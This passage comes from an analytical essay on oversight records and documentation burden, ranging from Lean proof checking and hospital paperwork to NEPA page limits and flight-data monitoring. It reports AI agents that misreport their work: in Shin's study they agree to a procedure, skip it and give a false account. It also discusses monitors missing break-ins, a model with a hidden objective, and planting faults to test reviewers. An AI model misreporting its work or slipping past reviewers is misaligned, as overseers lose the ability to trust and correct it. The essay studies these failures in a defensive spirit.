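Checking the documents alone is much cheaper. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes software that searches the web for what developers have published about a model. Three language models then rate the information on each topic as detailed, superficial or absent, by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The biggest gaps were in information about deceptive behaviour, false answers and child safety.

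A regulator could use such a list to decide which questions to ask. But the score measures how complete a document is, not whether it is accurate. The Nimrod safety case described a fire-suppression system that did not exist. Describing that system in detail would have raised the document's score, and saying that there was no such system might have lowered it.

Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers might write to improve their scores. They argue that this is hard because vague statements score badly. Such scoring will stop developers from gaining points with empty headings, but language models are very good at producing detail that sounds specific.

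### Why a computer can check a proof

Mathematics is the clearest case where checking can be easy enough to keep up with easy writing. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write out a theorem and every step of its proof for a computer to check. Lean addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result.

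Suppose an AI proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, adds them to get 2m + 2n, and factors this as 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules. If the AI had written 2(m − n) in the last step, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

Lean's kernel can check a proof without knowing why the author chose a step or whether the author is reliable. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, points out that other people can export the proof and check it with separate software. A longer proof takes more computing time but very little extra human attention.

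In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean. That leaves about 400 that mathematicians have to check by reading. The day after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The kernel would catch a wrong sign in a step of a formal proof, as in the example about even numbers.

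People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean, writes a proof and has a separate checker verify every step. If the translation left out a condition, the checker could approve a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A theorem and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so people have less to check.

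Checking a proof also can't settle complaints about how someone did the research. On August 1, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had published ten earlier results with Lean code. That month, experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) accused the company of breaking academic norms.

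### Which safety claims can a computer check?

Some claims about software can be checked the way theorems are. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests can only try some of them.

For an AI system, the possibilities range from a full proof to very little:

| Claim | What a computer could check | What would remain uncertain |
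| --- | --- | --- |
| The payment program never refunds more than $500 | A proof that covers every input | Whether an agent could pay by another route |
| Nobody has changed last month's log | A digital fingerprint stored elsewhere | Whether the log was complete to begin with |
| The agent opened all 50 files | The log of its actions | Whether it took the contents into account |
| The chatbot's error rate is below 5% | Its answers to questions with known answers | Whether real users ask similar questions |
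| The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Some of the test results | Most of the argument |

An engineer can prove that the refund limit holds even though nobody can predict everything the agent will do, because the proof covers the ordinary program between the agent and the bank account. Developers could make more claims checkable this way by putting strict limits around a model instead of trying to prove how the model behaves.

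That approach doesn't help much with a claim such as Anthropic's that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". No one has defined such capabilities precisely enough for a kernel to check the claim, and the evidence comes from experiments that could have missed something. AI can look for weak points in the argument, but it can't certify the conclusion the way Lean certifies a theorem.

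### Agents that misreport their own work

An agent's description of its work is convenient for a busy reviewer, but it can be wrong. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared what AI agents wrote about their work with logs of what they did. The study covered 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

In the main experiment, an agent had to check 50 files and could either open them one at a time or use a tool that handled them all together. Under the default wording, none of the six models opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the requested procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

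This headline result is weaker than it looks, because the default wording, which Shin gives as "check these files", does not ask for any particular procedure. When another version explicitly told the agents not to read the files in a batch, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, but Llama 3.3 complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did.

Compliance also depended on the task. When Shin asked agents to record a reason for each decision, they did so 97% of the time, but they followed instructions to find and mask personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so access to one can't explain the failure.

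These were separate tasks, but a company might well give one agent both instructions, and could then have a tidy audit trail for work the agent had done on unmasked personal data. Shin attributes the behavior to developers training models on people's ratings of their text, because the raters do not see which steps a model skipped. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The problem was easy to correct once someone knew about it. A single follow-up message fixed all 30 default-wording sessions in which Shin tried it.

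The problem was much harder to notice from the agent's text. Nine people read the output from 29 sessions without seeing the logs. The agent had followed the procedure in 15 of those sessions, and in all 15 the majority failed to recognise this, so they distrusted honest accounts as well as false ones. AI judges sorted the sessions into three categories and were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, with the best reaching 60%. Random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95% accurate, but it only had to choose between two categories, which is easier.

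Shin also offers a mathematical proof that no reader, human or AI, can reliably detect the gap from text alone, because processing a text cannot add information that was not in it. But the proof assumes that the text contains no clues about the behaviour in question, and real reports often contain some. If an agent claims to have read file 37 but misstates its contents, anyone with the file can tell. The AI judges scored better than chance, which suggests that the texts they read contained some clues too.

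More capable readers could therefore outperform Shin's, but checking the log is much more dependable. The software that runs the agent's tools writes the log, so the agent's account of events does not affect it. This holds only while the agent can't edit the log or take unlogged actions.

### Errors that the writer and the reader share

Having a second AI check the first one's work helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models approves 10% of bad entries. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote approves 2.8% of them. If all three are wrong about the same entries, the vote approves 10%, no better than one model alone.

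Language models probably fall somewhere in between, since developers train them on similar text with similar methods. The three judges used by Mamirov and colleagues might agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake. A comparison with human scorers would have helped to tell which, but the researchers report none.

The overlap could be greater when a model checks the work of related models. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, Claude reviewed transcripts of other Claude models. A model that doesn't recognise an action as wrong while carrying it out might also miss it when reviewing a transcript later. But it is easier for a model to recognise a break-in when asked to look for one than to realise partway through a task that it is committing one. Anthropic could measure the overlap by having people and other companies' models review a sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

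A checker that works differently from the writer is less likely to make the same errors. Lean's kernel, which checks mathematical proofs, is not a language model, so the quality of the writing does not affect its result. The same is true of a program that compares two digital fingerprints.

### Writers who know that software is reading

People also change how they write when they know software will read it. Some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news, according to Bloomberg Government. Levy teaches a class in which students try to get a more favourable AI reading of an annual report only by reordering its sections. This can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a document. Other students then try to undo the effect.

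Managers also adjust their tone. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* describes a study in which managers of companies with more machine readers spoke in more positive and excited tones on conference calls. A developer could adjust the tone of a safety report in the same way if it knew which model a regulator used. The regulator could vary the model or shuffle the sections before each reading, but the developer could test its drafts against several models. Hospitals and insurers are already in a similar contest over bills.

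Companies that use AI to write may also convey less, even if they don't mean to mislead anyone. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than five million sentences about business risks from American companies. AI-generated sentences became 38% more common after ChatGPT came out, and investors seemed to learn less from sections with more of them. That may be because companies with less to report were more willing to let AI write the section. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls, found that managers with stronger reasons to distort what they reported relied less on AI-generated text, which is evidence against deliberate deception.

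### What nobody recorded

An AI can't recover facts that a record leaves out just by reading it. If a compliance report lists only passed checks, an AI summary of it can't mention the failed ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so records of how AI systems reach their answers are also becoming less complete.

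Better AI readers might even lead people to record or publish less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examines companies' voluntary forecasts of their own results. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, companies whose analysts had technical backgrounds cut back on these forecasts, compared with other companies, by an amount equal to 19.8% of the average. Investors reacted faster to what the companies published, but share prices did not contain significantly more information overall.

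In the paper's explanation, an AI reader may mistake unrelated material for a forecast when a company has published none. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent and sometimes be mistaken for one with better news. Investors know these mistakes happen, so they give less weight to real forecasts, which makes publishing one less worthwhile.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, since an analyst's background only suggests how much AI the analyst uses. Companies that attract technical analysts may also have become more uncertain about their own future when AI took off, and so less willing to make forecasts. Current models make things up less often than ChatGPT did in 2023, so the effect should be weaker now. A regulator can limit the problem by making important disclosures compulsory, but it first has to know which disclosures to require.

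## What has cut paperwork or made records useful to overseers?

Hospitals have cut paperwork by asking nurses which entries to delete. Flight records are useful to airlines because particular people have to act on them. As far as anyone has measured, a national target for American clinicians and page limits on environmental reviews have achieved much less.

### Asking staff what to delete

In October 2017, Hawaii Pacific Health asked all its employees to nominate anything in its electronic health record that was "poorly designed, unnecessary, or just plain stupid". *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff* (Ashton, 2018) describes the nominations. A nurse who cared for adolescents kept seeing a row labelled "cord", which was for newborns' umbilical stumps. The software should have hidden it once a patient was 30 days old, but nobody had set that up.

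The most time-consuming item was a box that nurses and aides clicked after their hourly rounds so that managers could check that the rounds took place. Each click took 24 seconds, which added up to about 1,700 hours a month across four hospitals. The record was also poor, because staff clicked by rote and the entries didn't always match the care they had given. The hospitals removed the box and relied on the nurses' ordinary notes.

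After about a year, nurses and physicians had made 188 requests. The organisation had completed 87 and rejected 26 as impossible, and the rest were in progress or waiting. It could not delete what outsiders demanded. For example, nurses asked for a shorter admission form, but everything left on it was there for regulators or billing.

Ashton did not measure total documentation time, and thought it was too early to see any effect on how engaged employees felt. The 1,700 hours are an estimate based on the number of clicks. But it is hard to see what else could have saved that time, so the cause is clearer here than in most studies of documentation.

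HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, tested a redesigned nursing record 30 days after introducing it. The American Hospital Association's *HCA Healthcare* (2018) reports that the new record saved 30 minutes per 12-hour shift, or about 4%. Some of the saving came from monitors that sent patients' vital signs straight to the record. HCA also moved data collection for process improvement into other systems, so part of the work may have continued there.

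HCA reviews proposed changes to the record at a series of levels, from the local hospital up to a national council of chief nursing officers. This should slow the return of paperwork, because anyone who wants to add a box has to persuade colleagues that it is worth every nurse's time.

Other hospitals have copied the idea. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses using tech to 'dump the junk'* describes a similar programme at Ballad Health in Tennessee and reports a 70% cut in alerts that interrupt staff at Hackensack Meridian. Hawaii Pacific Health removed 10 of its 12 most frequent physician alerts because doctors were ignoring them. Removing an ignored alert does little harm, but it makes patients safer only if doctors then pay more attention to the rest.

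### A target without a baseline

The 25x5 initiative, which grew out of a symposium in early 2021, had a much bigger goal. It aimed to reduce American clinicians' documentation burden to 25% of its existing level by 2025, according to Columbia DBMI's *25x5 Symposium Drives Ongoing Efforts to Reduce Documentation Burden on U.S. Clinicians*. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) took over the initiative in December 2021. By October 2023, AMIA's *25x5 Policy Reforms to Reduce Documentation Burden* (2023) gave the deadline as December 2026.

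That deadline has arrived, but nobody can say precisely how far the burden has fallen because there is no starting figure. AMIA began its regular survey only in April 2024, three years after the symposium. Healthcare Innovation's *AMIA Survey* (2024) reports that 77% of respondents in the first round finished work late or worked at home because of documentation. Among physicians, 75% had noticed no recent decrease in the time or effort documentation takes, according to FPM (2024), a journal for family doctors.

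The survey asks for opinions, such as whether the time spent on documentation is appropriate, and a clinician whose paperwork had halved might still answer no. *TrendBurden* (Strachna, Boventer and colleagues, 2026) also shows that responses fell from 1,253 in the first round to 308 in June 2026, so a change in the scores could reflect a change in who responded. The next round opens in spring 2027, after the deadline.

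AMIA's list of reforms includes a standard measure of documentation burden, which the goal of a 75% cut needed from the start. Many of the other reforms depend on government agencies and software companies. A task force can only ask them to change, whereas a hospital can delete a row from its own forms. AMIA also opposes moving the burden from clinicians to other staff or to patients. That principle deserves wider use, because such a shift would look like a success in a survey of doctors alone.

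### Page limits and appendices

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as approving a power line across federal land. The longest document this can lead to is an environmental impact statement. Federal rules used to say that its text should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex proposals.

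Agencies mostly ignored those page limits. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 final statements with a median length of 447 pages. Only 7% were 150 pages or shorter. These counts somewhat overstate the excess because they include summaries, contents lists and other material that the limits did not cover. By text alone, about 19% of the 2018 statements met the lower limit and 51% met the higher one.

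In June 2023, Congress wrote the page limits into law. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) compared energy-related environmental impact statements from before and after, counting every 500 words of body text as a page. The median fell from 260 pages to 212, but 35% of the later statements still exceeded 300 pages, the higher of the two limits. The comparison doesn't show that the law caused the drop, and many of the later statements were probably under way before it passed.

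The main text may have got shorter because agencies moved material into appendices, which don't count towards the limit. *Dan Farber Weighs in on NEPA Permitting Reform* (2023), a blog post signed SF, quotes Farber, a law professor, predicting that the limit would be "meaningless" for this reason. Appendices to final statements from 2013 to 2018 already had a median length of 423 pages and an average of 1,042, partly because they often included public comments.

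Some official advice encouraged moving material out of the main text. The Department of the Interior's *Sample Page Budget for Initial Planning* has a column headed "OUT: Move to a reference document or appendix". It allows a complex statement 300 pages of appendices in addition to 300 pages of text, so a 600-page statement could comply. The department's *Tip 10* advises against simply moving details into appendices, but it suggests using technical reports and web pages, which would also be outside the limit.

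The Department of Energy (2026) tried to close this gap in its July procedures for environmental assessments, a shorter kind of review limited to 75 pages. Appendices may hold data and calculations but no further analysis, "because that would circumvent the congressionally mandated page limits". An official must also certify that the document covers the most important considerations and that anything left out was less important. This gives critics someone to ask about an omission, but they still have to notice it themselves.

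Nobody seems to have measured whether appendices grew after 2023. Zapatka and Landau left them out of their analysis. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compared economics papers by the same researchers and found that those disclosing AI use were about five pages longer. About seven-tenths of the extra length was in the appendices, which a count of the main text would miss. The analysis was exploratory, and disclosure is an imperfect sign of who used AI. Still, a regulator that limited the length of the main text in AI companies' risk reports would be wise to count the words in the attachments too.

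Exempting small projects has probably saved far more environmental paperwork than page limits have, though an exemption is a saving only if the project was harmless. Of about 32,000 energy-related reviews in Zapatka and Landau's data, 91% used the shortest procedure, which takes days or weeks. Agencies can also reuse work: impact statements that built on an earlier study of a whole programme took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for standard ones. The programme-wide study took 914 days, so at those speeds the approach saves time overall from the second project onward. These durations are in calendar days and come from small samples.

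### Who reads flight data?

Airlines collect data from routine flights as well as from crashes. In flight-data monitoring, they download recordings of speed, height, engine settings and much else after routine flights. Software flags any flight that crossed a set limit, for example by descending too fast near the runway. An analyst at the airline then checks whether the event was real.

The data don't show why the pilots acted as they did, so somebody has to ask them. In American programmes, a "gatekeeper" usually does this. The gatekeeper is often a representative of the pilots' union and can identify the crew without telling their managers. If the same event keeps happening at one airport, the airline can change its training or procedures, or ask the authorities to change the approach. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, generally can't use the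 data to punish pilots unless they acted criminally or deliberately.

Confidential reporting catches problems that don't cross a preset limit, such as two confusingly similar instructions. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report to NASA instead of the regulator that could suspend their licences. Analysts with aviation experience read the reports, remove names and send alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. American banks, by contrast, risk a fine when they leave something out.

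Flying became much safer over the decades when these programmes spread, but aircraft, warning systems and training also improved, so it is hard to isolate the programmes' effect. Counting voluntary reports doesn't help either, because people might file more of them when flying is more dangerous or when they trust the programmes more.

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that existing data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time.

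Gizmodo reports that investigators counted 15,214 close encounters between aircraft, 85 of them serious, and said the FAA had reviewed such events case by case. Someone who looks at one near miss may reasonably conclude that both pilots saw each other and nothing needs to change, and is unlikely to ask whether the helicopter route is in the wrong place without comparing all 85. The FAA was supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had done so.

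Controllers in the airport's tower had also repeatedly warned the FAA about the lack of separation between helicopters and one runway's approach path, according to Michigan Public (2026). The gap was 75 feet at best. The FAA had the records and could have acted on them by moving the helicopter route.

### What the successful cases have in common

Records seem to be more useful when a particular person has to read them. NASA's analysts have that job, but effectively nobody did for the Nimrod safety case, which the independent adviser approved without reading. Having a reader wasn't enough at Reagan National, where somebody was reviewing near misses, so the reader's task also has to be broad enough to reveal a pattern.

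A reader is more likely to act if the organisation has decided in advance what it will do about a bad result. For example, the FAA could have had a rule to close any route with five serious near misses in a year until an official justified reopening it in writing. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a rule of this kind, but the company itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

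To cut paperwork, organizations have to remove old requirements from their documentation tools as well as from the rules. When Medicare dropped its old documentation requirements in 2021, doctors' templates stayed the same and notes did not immediately get shorter. Hawaii Pacific Health and HCA changed the screens where staff enter records. When an AI developer adds a new test to its reports, it could also decide at the same meeting which older test to drop, and then remove that test from the reporting software.

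Independent evidence makes a false record easier to spot. A flight recorder's data don't depend on the pilot's memory, and the pilot can supply explanations missing from the data. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft lacked this kind of independent check.

Truck drivers' electronic logs had all four features. Inspectors read them, violations had consequences, the devices replaced paper logs, and the driving time came from the engine. Drivers kept to their hours, but small carriers did not have fewer crashes. The four features may therefore help overseers control what a record measures, which is not always the harm they care about. None of these comparisons is an experiment, so the four features are reasonable guesses.

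### Planting faults

An organisation can test whether its own AI oversight records work by putting known faults into them and checking whether reviewers find them. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by showing them fake images of weapons among the real X-rays. Software engineers call a similar method "error seeding".

Suppose a company plants 20 faults, such as an unauthorised refund or an hour of missing entries, in a month of AI agents' logs. Reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. If they also find 35 real faults, and real faults are about as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about 50 real faults (35 ÷ 0.7), so reviewers missed about 15.

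Twenty is a small sample, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would leave between 5 and about 40 real faults undiscovered. The planted faults may also be more obvious than real ones, which would lead the company to overestimate how well its reviewers find faults. The company should also record how long each discovery took, since a fault that takes months to find, like Claude's false murder tip, may have done its damage by then.

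Where the company plants the fakes matters too. Reviewers may skip a whole set of transcripts, as Anthropic did in its search for break-ins. If that set holds 5% of all transcripts, 20 fakes scattered at random would all fall outside it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Putting at least one fake in every place where the company stores transcripts would prevent this. Somebody outside the review team has to keep a list of the fakes and remove them afterwards, or the test will make the records less accurate.

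Researchers have already tried this on AI systems and the people who check them. Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' permission requests. In 2025, its researchers also trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. These were one-off studies. No AI developer seems to have published results from regularly planting faults in the records its reviewers read, though evaluators inside the companies would be well placed to do it.

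### Counting decisions and withholding reports

A company can also count how often a document changes what somebody does. Before reading a risk report, the people in charge of a release would write down their current plan, such as "release on Tuesday with the usual safeguards". Afterward, they would write down their final decision and any passage that changed their minds. Without the first note, they could easily credit the report with a decision they had already made.

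If a company spends 500 hours a year writing and reading 50 reports, and the reports change four decisions, each change takes 125 hours. That could be worthwhile if one of them stopped a dangerous release. If the reports change no decisions, they might be useless, or every release might have been safe, or staff might have fixed problems earlier because they knew they would have to report them. Planting a serious fault in a draft report, and correcting it before anyone acts on it, would help distinguish the first explanation from the others.

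As far as public evidence shows, this kind of count has only been proposed for AI safety documents. Some individual changes are visible. For example, Anthropic revised a document after METR's reviews, though it may not have changed what it did with its models.

The simplest way to test whether a report is needed is to stop sending it for three months and see who asks for it. A company with many teams could randomly choose which ones stop receiving it, then compare how many problems each group catches. If nobody complains and the groups catch the same number of problems, the report is a good candidate for deletion. Reports required by law would have to be excluded from the test. Hospitals have come close to this by removing entries outright, but no AI company appears to have published such a trial.

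The test works well for routine reports but badly for records that people seldom need. If an investigator needs a log once every two years on average, a three-month trial has only about a 12% chance of including such an occasion. Nobody would have missed Anthropic's old test transcripts in the spring of 2026, a few months before they revealed the break-ins. The company running the trial should therefore stop sending the report but keep the data behind it.
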